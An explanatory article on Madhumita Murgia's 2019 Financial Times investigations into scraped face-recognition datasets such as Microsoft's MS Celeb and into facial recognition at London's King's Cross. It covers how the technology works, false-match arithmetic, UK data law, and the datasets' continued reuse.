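# Madhumita Murgia's 2019 investigations of face datasets and of facial recognition at King's Cross

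## How face recognition is trained and used, and what Murgia reported in 2019

Face recognition software compares images of faces to work out who someone is, or whether two pictures show the same person. In 2019 Madhumita Murgia, then European technology correspondent of the *Financial Times* (FT), wrote a run of articles about it. Some traced the photographs that companies and universities had collected, mostly without asking, to develop such software. Others dealt with cameras that scanned people's faces in London. The main ones were:

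- 10 April: Microsoft researchers had co-written three papers in 2018 with academics from China's National University of Defense Technology, on AI that could serve surveillance and censorship. Schwartz (2019), in *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on artificial intelligence*, summarised the story the same day.
- 19 April: Murgia's *Who's using your face?* (2019), a long FT Magazine article on face datasets and the people who turn up in them.
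- 6 June: Microsoft had withdrawn MS Celeb, its 2016 dataset of about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, passed on the news a day later.
- Early August: Murgia's *How London became a test case for using facial recognition in democracies* (2019), a feature that was out as an audio edition by 9 August.
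- 12 August: the King's Cross estate, a 67-acre private development beside the London railway station, had cameras with facial recognition. The Register's *Plot twist* (2019) took up the story that day.

These stories all carry Murgia's byline. Press Gazette's *British Journalism Awards 2019 finalists revealed* (2019) lists the magazine article and both London stories as her finalist entry for technology journalism. Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, cite her for the June story, and Harvey (2021), in *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)*, cites her for the 10 April story. The FT later followed up the King's Cross story by reporting the contents of a letter from the estate's chief executive to the Mayor of London. IAPP's *Letter reveals details for facial recognition at King's Cross* credits that report to the newspaper but names no reporter.

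Adam Harvey, the researcher just cited, was also a source, and the FT worked with him on the magazine article. He is an American in Berlin who had collected more than 300 face datasets and identified about 5,000 academic papers that cite them.

### From a face to a list of numbers

The software first finds the face in a picture and marks a few landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It then turns and scales the image so that every face sits in the same position. In the system that Dulhanty and Wong tested, the result is a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, which a neural network converts into 512 numbers. These numbers form the face template, which researchers also call an embedding. Faces are compared by how close their templates are to each other. The individual numbers don't usually correspond to a recognizable feature, such as the width of a nose.

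Write f(x) for the template of picture x. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two templates, if one thinks of each as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions:

cos(f(x), f(y)) = f(x) · f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖)

The cosine runs from −1 to 1, and the software reports a match when it exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a surveillance system for live cameras, uses 0.35. A threshold this low can work because two unrelated arrows in so many dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, where the cosine is 0. Each template takes about 2 kilobytes, so ten thousand would fit in 20 megabytes. Some systems use the straight-line distance between templates instead. When all templates have the same length, this ranks pairs in the same order, as *ScoreShield* (2026) points out.

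The network learns where to place each face from a training dataset, in which every picture carries a label for the person shown. Google's FaceNet, from 2015, did this with three pictures at a time: an anchor picture a, another picture p of the same person, and a picture n of somebody else. Training adjusts the network, over millions of such triples, until as many as possible satisfy

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

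where m is a fixed safety margin. In words, two pictures of one person should end up closer together than pictures of two different people, with room to spare. ArcFace, the 2019 model that Dulhanty and Wong audited, applies a margin to the angle between templates, but the aim is the same.

The network therefore needs many varied pictures of each person. Two near-identical studio portraits help it very little, because the things it has to learn to disregard (shadow, age, a turned head, a scarf) are the same in both. Murgia writes that the US defence department built an early face database in the 1990s by paying military personnel to pose in studios, and that by 2007 researchers had begun to realise that systems built on such pictures would fail in the real world. That year the University of Massachusetts, Amherst released Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of named faces scraped from online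 news stories, and the internet became the default source of face pictures.

Varied training data doesn't remove the difficulty, though. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark with pictures sorted by difficulty, tested a network trained on WebFace260M, a very large web collection. The network separated same-person pairs from pairs of strangers almost perfectly on good frontal pictures. On covered, low-resolution or sideways faces, the same-person scores dropped so far that a large share of them overlapped with the strangers' scores, so no threshold could separate the two cleanly.

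A trained network can make a template of any face, including faces that were not in its training data. Being in MS Celeb therefore did not put anyone on a watchlist, and software trained on it can also recognize people who were left out. To measure how much difference inclusion makes, Dulhanty and Wong took an ArcFace model trained on a cleaned version of MS Celeb and chose 1,000 people who were in that data and 1,000 who were not, with 50 pictures of each. They hid one picture of a person among about a million pictures of strangers, searched for it with each of the other 49, and repeated this for every picture. The hidden picture was the top match in 79.71% of searches for people in the training data and 75.73% for the rest.

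So being in the training data harms people slightly, by making them about four percentage points more likely to be recognised. That figure may slightly overstate what the model learned about them. The test and training pictures both came from web collections of celebrities, which could share photographs, and a model may do better on a picture it has already seen. The effect on people outside the training data is far larger, since the model picked them out of a million faces three times in four.

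### Training, benchmarking and live use

A benchmark is a fixed set of images that developers use to test and compare models. It can be much smaller than a training dataset. LFW, which became the most widely used face recognition benchmark, has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, while Harvey, in *Origins and Endpoints*, puts Google's internal collection at over 200 million images of 8 million people. In principle, developers never train a model on the images used to test it, but some collections have served both purposes. MS Celeb's creators presented it as both a dataset and a benchmark.

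This distinction matters for the magazine article, which opens with Jillian York, a digital rights activist who found out that nearly a dozen images of her were in what Murgia calls a US government database used to train facial recognition algorithms. The database is called Iarpa Janus Benchmark-C. If a laboratory used it only as a benchmark, York's face did not directly shape the laboratory's model. Harvey argues that developers change their models in response to test results, so test images influence the final product too. That seems right, although this influence is weaker than the word "train" suggests. Murgia's later statement that the images in such datasets serve to "train and benchmark" algorithms is broader and safer.

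Benchmark scores are also a weaker guide to performance on a street than they appear. The ArcFace model scored 99.83% on LFW, which tests whether two pictures show the same person. On MegaFace, where the same model had to find a person among a million other faces, it ranked the right face first 81.91% of the time. LFW's standard test also has only 3,000 pairs of strangers, and a live camera can film 3,000 strangers in a morning. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, notes that at an error rate of one in 10,000, one would expect fewer than one mistaken pair in the whole LFW test, which is too few to measure that rate.

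In live use nobody has labelled the faces in advance and most of them belong to people the operator has no interest in. Here it helps to keep two kinds of comparison apart. Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one check: the phone compares the face in front of it with the stored template of its owner, and the only possible answers are yes and no. The owner has set this up and knows that it is happening. Live facial recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist, the set of people whom the operator has told the system to look for. For each face in view, the software

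1. makes a template,
2. compares it with every template on the watchlist,
3. takes the closest one, and
4. raises an alert if the similarity is above the threshold, and otherwise reports no match.

The software has to make a template of a person's face before it can check whether they are on the watchlist. A live system therefore processes the face of every passer-by it detects, even if the watchlist is short and the system quickly deletes templates that don't match. In *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2021), treats this as the main difference from one-to-one uses, because the camera collects data from everyone within range, often without their awareness, choice or control.

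### False matches and missed matches

A false match is an alert that wrongly picks out a passer-by as someone on the watchlist. The arithmetic is simple but the results tend to surprise people, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 50,000 people a day walk past a camera and the system wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000. That gives

50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 wrong alerts a day.

The system gives five false alerts if nobody on the list walks past. If one listed person does and the system spots them, it gives six alerts, five of them false. An operator could then truthfully say that the system wrongly flags 0.01% of passers-by, and a critic that 83% of its alerts are false.

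Public arguments about the technology have often confused these two figures. Privacy International's *King's Cross has been watching you* reports a "failure rate of 98%" for one early set of British police trials, in which the system wrongly identified 102 people as suspects, and a figure of 91% for South Wales Police. The 98% is the share of alerts that were wrong, which implies that about two were correct. Without the number of people who walked past, it can't be used to work out how often the software erred per face. A police officer can use it to judge how much to trust an alert, which probably matters more to the person being stopped.

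The number of wrong alerts also depends on the length of the watchlist. Technical papers generally state the false match rate per pair of pictures, whereas the example above states it per passer-by. If the list has 100 faces, the system makes 100 comparisons for each passer-by. A rate of one in 10,000 per comparison then becomes roughly one in 100 per passer-by, and the same crowd produces about 500 wrong alerts a day. To reduce that to five a day, the operator would need a rate of about one in a million per comparison.

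The operator can get there by raising the threshold, but genuine matches then fail too, because a blurred or half-turned picture of a listed person also scores below a perfect one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 listed people are among the 50,000:

| Threshold | Passers-by wrongly flagged | Wrong alerts a day | Listed people missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1 |
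| Middle | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 2 |
| High | 1 in 100,000 | one every two days | 6 |

The best row depends on what an alert leads to. A shop where staff quietly take a second look can tolerate more wrong alerts than a police force that stops people in the street.

Better software improves the results in every row. According to *Position*, the best current systems miss fewer than 1% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 10,000 per comparison. But that figure comes from test photographs, and the Brazilian results above show how far scores can fall with worse pictures. According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), the ideal threshold also changes with the software, the conditions of use and the demographics of the people scanned, so operators must work it out again for each deployment. Dulhanty and Wong found a demographic gap of this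 kind in their experiment. Among people outside the training data, the model put the right picture first 77.30% of the time for men and 74.17% for women.

### The law on face data

UK data protection law applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. This includes ordinary CCTV footage of a recognisable person. A face template is also biometric data, which is drawn from bodily or behavioural traits and allows a person to be uniquely identified. The ICO stresses that people cannot easily change this data, unlike a password. When an organisation uses biometric data to identify someone, the law treats it as special category data, like health records and religious beliefs.

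Any organisation that runs a live system therefore needs a lawful basis for handling personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh. For special category data it must also meet a further condition, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Consent is hard to rely on when the system scans people as they walk down a street. The organisation must also show that the scanning is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, treat people fairly and be open about what it is doing. The ICO concludes that the bar is high for indiscriminate live scanning in public places, which it defines as any space outside the home, whoever owns it. Police use for law enforcement falls under a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018.

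These rules date from 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect and the Data Protection Act 2018 replaced most of the Data Protection Act 1998. The 1998 Act already required a legal ground and fair handling for footage of identifiable people, but its list of "sensitive personal data" did not include biometrics, and its maximum fine was £500,000. The GDPR added biometric data used for identification to the specially protected categories, required a written impact assessment before high-risk processing, and raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

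Murgia's King's Cross story came out more than a year after the GDPR took effect. However, the developer said that two cameras had used facial recognition between May 2016 and March 2018, according to Research Live's *Facial recognition tech 'not currently used' at King's Cross*. If those dates are right, the system stopped about two months before the GDPR applied, and the Data Protection Act 1998 governed its use.

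## The face datasets and Microsoft's withdrawal of MS Celeb

Harvey's catalogue of face datasets grew out of an art project, MegaPixels. According to the project's description, reproduced in beSpacific's *MegaPixels*, it began as an installation in 2017, added datasets of pedestrians in 2018, and started publishing an analysis of each dataset online in April 2019. The site opened in the same week as Murgia's magazine article was published. Harvey later renamed it Exposing.ai. In January 2021 he added a tool that lets Flickr users check whether researchers had collected their photos, according to an announcement by KIM, a research group in Karlsruhe where he is a fellow.

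To trace a dataset, Harvey starts from the paper that introduced it and collects the later papers that cite it, sometimes thousands of them. He checks these by hand to see whether the authors must have had the images to do their work. Training or testing a model on the images counts as use. He excludes papers that only mention the dataset and papers whose authors used a model somebody else had trained on it, since people can share a model without the images. He maps the remaining papers by their authors' stated employers, so the locations are approximate.

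Murgia's figure of 5,000 papers predates this check. It counts papers that cite a dataset, including those that didn't use it. For MS Celeb, Harvey verified and mapped a little over 100 papers.

### Four datasets in the magazine article

IJB-C, the dataset that includes Jillian York, has 21,294 images of 3,500 people, as well as videos. The contractor Noblis compiled it for Iarpa, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its makers wanted people in a range of occupations and not only celebrities, which may explain why it includes activists. York's pictures dated from 2008 to 2015. About half a dozen were stills from YouTube videos of her talks, and two were photos that a friend had taken at closed meetings. Murgia also confirmed that the dataset included three board members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (York's employer), an Al Jazeera journalist and at least three Middle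 Eastern political activists. None of them had known they were in it. Users of the IJB series included SenseTime, which sells face recognition to the Chinese police, and NEC, which supplies law enforcement in the US, the UK and India.

Terry Boult, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs, wanted pictures of people who didn't know they were being photographed. The researchers pointed a camera with an 800 mm lens out of an office window and set it to shoot between classes, when the most students were crossing the lawn. It photographed about 1,700 of them on 20 days between February 2012 and September 2013. Boult told Murgia that state law didn't require him to get permission as long as he didn't know who the students were. But a face recognition benchmark has to record which pictures show the same person, so anyone with a named photo of a student could in principle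 search for that student in the set. At least four private companies had downloaded the set. None of them seems to have published any work with it, and Harvey's method can't detect users who don't publish.

The other two cases involved video. Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina filmed about 2,000 students with eight cameras as they walked between lectures, and released more than 14 hours of footage as Duke MTMC. The researchers had put up posters around the area, and one of them, Ergys Ristani, said that a review board had approved the work and that no student had asked to be left out. Murgia noted that the footage doesn't show whether the students had seen the posters. By April 2019, 96 institutions had cited the dataset. Harvey counted more than twice as many citations from China as from the United States.

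Brainwash was a café in San Francisco with a livestreaming camera. A Stanford researcher took 11,917 images from the stream on three days in October and November 2014. Huawei and Qualcomm cited the resulting dataset, and Harvey found that researchers affiliated with China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had used it in several projects.

Developers use Duke MTMC to train software that follows a pedestrian from one camera to the next, and Brainwash to train software that finds heads in a crowd, so neither is strictly a face recognition dataset. Murgia called both of them pedestrian datasets in April, but the subheading of the FT's June story called them "facial recognition data sets". The distinction makes little difference to the people in the footage, but it means that the two collections probably did little to make face recognition more accurate.

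### How Microsoft built MS Celeb

MS Celeb was far larger. In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016), all at Microsoft, wanted software that could name the person in a picture and link them to the right entry in a database of facts. For example, a photo of the actress Anne Hathaway should lead to her entry, not the one for Shakespeare's wife, who had the same name. The researchers set a target of one million people and invited other teams to compete.

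They drew up the list of names in two steps:

1. From Freebase, a public database with more than 50 million topics, they took the entries for real people, leaving out anyone whose appearance is unknown.
2. They ranked these people by how often they occur on the web and kept the top million.

So a "celebrity" was anyone with a Freebase entry who ranked high enough to be among the million people on the list. The most famous each appeared in more than a million web documents, but over 90% of the people listed appeared in fewer than 30, so a lecturer or a local reporter could easily qualify.

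Microsoft collected training images only for the top 100,000 names. The researchers entered each name into popular search engines and kept roughly the first 100 pictures. Software then found and cropped the faces, according to *Recognizing One Million Celebrities*, Microsoft Research's guide for the competing teams. Microsoft Research reported a final count of 10,490,534 images of 99,952 people, or about 105 each. Each record contained the picture, the web addresses of the picture and its page, the search query, the picture's rank in the results, and the person's Freebase identifier.

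Each picture was labelled with the name used to search for it, and nobody checked the labels. Image searches also return namesakes, colleagues and spouses, so the dataset almost certainly contains faces of people who were not on the list, filed under somebody else's name. Guo and colleagues openly acknowledged the errors, giving as one example a picture under Steve Jobs's name that blends his face with that of Ashton Kutcher, who played him in a film. They argued that neural networks can tolerate some wrong labels, and that cleaning the data was a good research problem in its own right.

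Checking by hand was also impractical. Checking some 30,000 images for the much smaller test set, with at least two people judging each one, took the researchers "hundreds of hours". Even if that means only 200, checking ten million images the same way would have taken about 70,000 hours. Competitors cleaned the data with software instead. One team, listed in Microsoft Research's *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016) under the initials NUS, trained a network on another face dataset and used it to make a template of every MS Celeb picture. The team then averaged the templates for each name and discarded a fixed share of the pictures, the ones furthest from that average.

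Microsoft gave out no pictures of the other 900,000 people, only their names and Freebase identifiers. The list could still do harm, because Microsoft Research released it for "algorithm training and data collection" and the competition rewarded teams for collecting. About a quarter of the people in the test set were missing from the training images, so a team had to find more faces to recognise more than 75% of the test set. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) describes one group that did this, at a laboratory that SenseTime runs jointly with the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The group used the names as search queries and added about 7 million images of another 285,000 people.

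### Two claims in the press

In June 2019, Murgia wrote in the FT article *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* that Microsoft had scraped the images "from search engines and videos" under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse copyrighted work on certain conditions. Other outlets repeated the claim. Roberts added that the faces came from websites like Flickr.

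Guo and colleagues' account doesn't support this. They describe image searches and don't mention videos or a Creative Commons filter. They do remark that popular people offer a better chance of finding pictures to redistribute "under certain licenses", but they don't name the licences. The records have no column for a licence. Microsoft Research also reduced the full pictures to thumbnails because of a "legal requirement", which would be odd for Creative Commons pictures, since all of those licences allow copying at full size.

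Search engines can filter by licence, so the researchers might have done this without saying so. More likely, the claim came from a mix-up with IJB-C, whose pictures did carry Creative Commons licences according to Murgia's April article. If so, Microsoft had less permission to use the pictures than the FT reported.

The other claim concerns the dataset's size. The magazine article describes MS Celeb as "a database of one million faces", while the June article gives 10 million, which is the correct figure for images. The dataset had not grown in between. One million is the number of names on its list, and the two figures are easy to confuse because the dataset's formal title is MS-Celeb-1M.

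### Who was in it

Most of the people in MS Celeb were American and British actors, by Harvey's account. A search for the word "journalist" in their Wikipedia descriptions also turned up 798 people, with 69,219 images between them. Harvey published a selection of 24 artists, writers, activists and officials from the full list of a million, several of them critics of surveillance, and gave the number of images wherever Microsoft had distributed any. Eight of the 24 have a number:

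| Person | Images |
|---|---|
| Ai Weiwei, artist and activist | 220 |
| Jeremy Scahill, journalist | 200 |
| Evgeny Morozov, writer on technology | 108 |
| Bruce Schneier, cryptologist | 107 |
| Cory Doctorow, blogger and journalist | 104 |
| Laura Poitras, filmmaker | 104 |
| Manal al-Sharif, women's rights activist | 101 |
| Glenn Greenwald, journalist | 86 |

The other sixteen were on the list by name only. They include all four people whom Murgia named in June as Harvey's examples of arguably private individuals in the dataset: the journalists Kim Zetter and Adrian Chen, Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *Surveillance Capitalism*, and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft had published their names as people for software to learn to recognise, but had not released images of their faces. The same was true of York. Adam Greenfield, the technology writer who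 told the FT that he was in no sense a public person, is not in Harvey's selection, so it is unclear which group he belonged to.

Harvey thinks it "more likely than not" that other organisations used the faces of people on the names-only list. The one collection he describes is too small to support this, since it covers 285,000 people, less than a third of the 900,000 on the list. Several such collections together might support it, but he gives no figures for them. The 798 journalists are enough to support the broader complaint that Microsoft stretched the word "celebrity" to cover people who merely work in public.

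### Companies, soldiers and citations

Murgia's story of 10 April, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on AI*, doesn't mention MS Celeb, but Harvey found that one of the three papers Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had written with NUDT researchers used images from the dataset. The paper's method uses the highlights on a face to work out the lighting around the person, and from that something about the surroundings that the camera did not capture. Pedro Domingos, a professor of AI at the University of Washington, suggested that an intelligence agency could use it to learn where a person of interest had been. Another of the papers was on machine reading, which the analyst Elsa Kania said could help with censorship.

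Microsoft replied that its researchers do fundamental work with scholars around the world, that the research complied with US and local laws, and that it publishes the results so that everyone can benefit. Some outside academics took a similar view. Andy Chun of City University of Hong Kong told the news agency AFP that the authors were in effect showing the whole world how to replicate their work (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). Publication is a fair answer to the charge of secret help, but it also lets an army read the papers. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America and one of the critics, told the FT that the Chinese government was already using such technologies for surveillance and to detain minorities. But none of the critics linked the methods in the three papers to a particular system in use.

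Researchers with military ties used MS Celeb together with Microsoft's own staff. But the lighting paper is weak support for Murgia's June statement that military researchers had trained facial recognition systems on the dataset, because it is not about recognising anyone. A cleaned list of 94,682 people from MS Celeb, which Harvey also connects with an NUDT project, comes closer to supporting her statement.

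The evidence is better for companies. Murgia named IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii, based on citations in research papers. Harvey adds Canon and Huawei. He points to a 2018 paper that reports using MS Celeb and was written by three employees of Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company. He also found four SenseTime papers, including one on software that infers a person's race and the size of their nose and chin.

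Microsoft's terms allowed only "non-commercial research". Yet a Beijing company, Faceall, took part in the first competition in 2016, and another, OrionStar, won in 2017. Microsoft had invited "the academic and industrial research community", so it presumably expected companies to enter. It is unclear whether they broke the terms, because a company can do research that it doesn't sell.

A paper that passes Harvey's check shows that its authors used the images in an experiment, but not that their employer put the resulting model into a product or sold it. This matters most for Xinjiang, where China has interned Uighurs and other Muslims. Directly after her list of users, Murgia writes that SenseTime and Megvii supply equipment to officials there. MS Celeb may have helped to track Uighurs, as readers will probably conclude, but neither she nor Harvey traced a model from the dataset to a camera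 in Xinjiang. The method also misses companies that train on the images and publish nothing, because they leave no citation, as with the four that downloaded the Colorado set.

### The withdrawal

Microsoft took down the MS Celeb website, msceleb.org, without announcing it. By 28 May 2019 the address led to an error page and the download links no longer worked, although a second Microsoft site for research data still offered the dataset that day. Murgia broke the news on 6 June.

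Accounts differ on when Microsoft withdrew MS Celeb. Murgia wrote that Microsoft had acted "days after" the FT reported on companies' use of the data, which would mean late April if she had the magazine article in mind. Roberts also implies April. Harvey gives both April and May on the same page. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft pulls massive facial recognition database from internet* (2019) says "this week", meaning the first week of June, which can only be right if it refers to the second copy. The main site most likely went down between 19 April and 28 May.

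Reports also differ on what Microsoft took down. Motherboard found the webpage offline, whereas BetaNews' *Microsoft takes down huge MS-Celeb-1M facial recognition database* described a webpage that still worked but no longer offered the data. BetaNews may have been looking at the project's page on Microsoft's main site, which is still online.

Microsoft told the FT that the site "was intended for academic purposes" and that an employee who had since left the company had run it. It also said that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over" and that it was not aware of any implications under the GDPR. The two explanations are compatible, since the employee's departure after the challenge ended could have left nobody to look after the site.

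Neither explanation accounts for the timing. The last competitions finished in 2017, according to Microsoft Research, so the site stayed up for well over a year afterwards. Microsoft did not say when the employee had left. The first explanation also makes the project sound smaller than it was. Five Microsoft researchers signed the paper and helped to organise the competition, and the company announced the release in its own name.

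Duke MTMC and Brainwash disappeared in the same weeks. Duke did not reply to the FT. Harvey recounts that Ristani's team closed its website and that, after the student newspaper ran several articles, the dataset's author apologised to the students and admitted that the collection had violated the university's ethics standards. Stanford offered no apology and told the FT that it had removed Brainwash at the request of an author of a study that had used it.

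Harvey says that Microsoft acted in response to his research and the FT's investigation. Microsoft has never said so, and Murgia reported only the order of events. But three institutions withdrew three datasets within seven weeks of an article that discussed all three, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The evidence for a link is strongest at Duke, because of the apology. Stanford gave a different reason, but the author who made the request may well have read the article. The reporting very probably determined when Microsoft closed its site, though the company had little reason to keep it open after the competition ended. It is impossible to say how much credit belongs to the FT and how much to Harvey, because the article and his website appeared in the same week and drew on the same research.

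## Copies after the withdrawal and the dispute over scraped faces

By the time Microsoft closed msceleb.org, laboratories around the world already had the files. The dataset reappeared in June 2019 on Academic Torrents, where researchers share large files directly between their computers. Harvey's *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* records 44 downloads by 10 June and copies in at least nine countries. Most of the sharing came from Hyper.ai, a Chinese AI company that said it was serving teachers and students. Harvey also told Murgia that people were posting the files on GitHub, Dropbox and Baidu Cloud, free of any conditions Microsoft had set.

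Other researchers passed on parts of the dataset in new forms. In October 2019 a workshop at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), one of the field's main conferences, held a face recognition contest whose entrants could download 25 gigabytes of cropped MS Celeb faces. Imperial College London and InsightFace, a Chinese face recognition project, organised the contest, and Huawei and the Chinese company DeepGlint put up the prize money. The derived dataset MS1MV3 probably began with this download, since later papers cite the contest as its source.

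Racial Faces in the Wild, another derived dataset, came out before the withdrawal. Its makers wanted to reduce racial bias in face recognition. They uploaded MS Celeb faces to Face++, an online service run by Megvii, and used the race scores it returned to sort people into four groups of 3,000. Harvey thinks it highly likely that Megvii holds templates of everyone in MS Celeb. The uploads don't show that Megvii kept anything, but its own researchers had worked with MS Celeb, so the company had access to the dataset without them.

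Microsoft's researchers kept using the dataset too. In November 2019, five months after the company told the FT that the challenge was over, some of them posted a paper on software that classifies small facial movements. They had used MS Celeb for the first stage of training, and they released a smaller version of the dataset on GitHub.

### How much use continued

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured the effect of the withdrawals. From their list of 54 face and person datasets, they chose LFW, the most cited, and MS Celeb and Duke MTMC, the most cited of those withdrawn. They collected papers that cited any of the three or their better-known derivatives, and read a sample of 946 to see which data each had used. For MS Celeb, they found 1,404 papers and read 276.

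In the papers published in 2020, they counted 54 uses of MS Celeb:

| What the researchers used | Uses in the 2020 sample |
|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 |
| A derived dataset | 17 |
| A model already trained on MS Celeb | 26 |

That count comes from a one-fifth sample, so it implies roughly 270 uses in a year. Peng and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds, because they could not find every derivative. But some of the 2020 papers may report work that began before the withdrawal, so the figure doesn't show that 270 groups ignored it. Duke MTMC, whose author had apologised, also stayed in use, with 73 uses in the 2020 sample, all but one through derived datasets.

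The 26 uses of trained models matter most for the people pictured, because these models would still work if every copy of the images were deleted. A trained model contains only the numbers that a network learned from the photographs, and anyone can download it and build on it.

Microsoft's licence should have prevented much of this, because it allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistribution of the dataset or anything derived from it. But the licence disappeared when the website went down. Of 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS Celeb, only three kept the non-commercial condition. Nine had standard open-source licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. Peng and colleagues count all 18 of these as commercially licensed, which overstates the number, since a missing licence strictly gives no permission.

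Microsoft also never asked anyone to stop using the data. When the Tiny Images collection was withdrawn over offensive labels, its creators asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Microsoft said only that its challenge was over, which gave researchers with copies no reason to delete them. A clear request might not have reached everyone, but conference reviewers could have cited it.

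### The derived datasets in 2025 and 2026

Seven years later, researchers still routinely use data from MS Celeb. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, trained models on MS1MV3, which has 5,179,510 images of 93,431 people. They wanted to know which errors remained after years of cleaning. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by 15% and slightly improved the results. They also found 1,887 cases of one person filed under two or more labels, as well as pictures of cartoons and statues. They cite the 2019 contest as their source and do not mention that Microsoft withdrew the original.

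MS1MV2, an earlier cleaned version with about 5.8 million images, was still available from its makers in 2025. *FaceLiVTv2* (2026), a face recognition model designed for phones, was trained on Glint360K, which extends MS1MV2 to about 17 million images of 360,232 people. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including models trained on all three datasets. Major conferences now caution authors against using withdrawn data, but Microsoft withdrew only MS Celeb itself, so an author can use MS1MV3 and think the warning doesn't apply.

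Microsoft's list of names has been reused as well. WebFace260M, a collection of 260 million images, took some of its names from MS Celeb. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) searched its cleaned version, WebFace42M, for people from other datasets. Their software flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 as present. It also flagged 14.3% of the people in IJB-C, the benchmark that includes Jillian York, although the makers of WebFace260M had tried to remove them. A manual check of 100 IJB-C flags confirmed about 69%, so the true share for IJB-C is nearer one in ten. The MS1MV3 figure may be too high for the same reason. Still, most people in MS Celeb would probably remain in a large training dataset even if every copy of Microsoft's images disappeared.

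This overlap also makes face recognition look more accurate than it is. Dai and colleagues used faces from MS1MV3 to test a model trained on WebFace42M, then removed the people who seemed to be in both datasets and tested it again. The share of genuine pairs that the model missed rose 3.6 times at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 13.9 times at one in a million. This happened because training pushes the people in the data away from everyone else, so they seldom get high scores against strangers. A lower threshold can then achieve the chosen false match rate, and fewer genuine pairs fall below it. Most people who walk past a street camera are not in the training data, so a threshold set using overlapping datasets would produce more false matches there than in the test.

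### Training on faces of people who don't exist

Researchers can now train facial recognition models on artificially generated faces instead of real ones. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, reviewed 25 datasets of such faces and compared the best of them with real ones. The figures below are average accuracies on three standard tests in which a model must decide whether two pictures show the same person. All the models have the same basic design.

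| Training dataset | Faces | Images | Accuracy | Errors per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glint360K | Real | 17 million | 99.14% | 0.9 |
| MS1MV3 | Real | 5.2 million | 98.87% | 1.1 |
| MS1MV2 | Real | 5.8 million | 98.66% | 1.3 |
| VariFace | Synthetic | 6 million | 97.22% | 2.8 |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 0.5 million | 96.52% | 3.5 |
| MorphFace | Synthetic | 1.2 million | 95.80% | 4.2 |

The claim that synthetic faces now rival real ones rests largely on a comparison with CASIA-WebFace, a small collection of real faces from 2014. Models trained on the synthetic dataset VariFace do better than those trained on CASIA-WebFace when VariFace has twelve times as many images, but slightly worse when both have about half a million. Models trained on the best synthetic dataset still make about two and a half times as many errors as those trained on MS1MV3, which derives from MS Celeb. VariFace's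 makers have not released it. A laboratory that wants the best results therefore still has a reason to use MS Celeb's descendants, though the gap is small enough that many could do without them.

Synthetic faces don't fully solve the problem of consent, because most of the software that generates them learned from real faces, often scraped ones. An exception is DigiFace-1M, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe as a successor to MS Celeb. Microsoft released the dataset, which it built from 3D scans of 511 people who had agreed to take part. On a harder set of five tests, a model trained on half a million of its images was much less accurate than one trained on CASIA-WebFace, scoring 83.45% compared with 94.70%.

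Benchmarks may be easier to replace than training data, since a benchmark mainly has to rank models correctly. In the 2026 study, the synthetic datasets MorphFace and Vec2Face ranked the 24 models much as the real benchmarks did. A laboratory could use them to compare models without a collection like IJB-C, although they were less reliable on the rare pairs of strangers who look very similar.

### The case for sharing faces

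The researchers' main argument for sharing face data was that without it, universities could not compete with Facebook and Google, which would have the best recognition software because they have billions of photos from their users. Karl Ricanek of the University of North Carolina Wilmington, who had created two public face datasets, made this argument to Murgia in 2019. He said he was more worried about the companies than about the government, because they know more about citizens and "we can't affect leadership at these companies".

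Facebook's figures support his view. Its researchers reported in 2015 that they had trained on 500 million images of 10 million people, fifty times as many images as MS Celeb had, and Facebook never published that collection. Open datasets also let outsiders check the technology. Harvey could tell York that she was in IJB-C because researchers could obtain the dataset, but nobody outside Google can look up who is in Google's collection. Studies of racial bias also need public face datasets.

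Researchers also pointed to uses beyond surveillance, such as scanning faces for signs of dementia or type 2 diabetes, or for drowsiness in drivers. This defence is weaker for MS Celeb, because software that detects dementia needs pictures labelled with a diagnosis, and MS Celeb's labels are names. The dataset can still help in the early stages of training, as it did for Microsoft's paper on facial movements, but that work doesn't require publishing the names.

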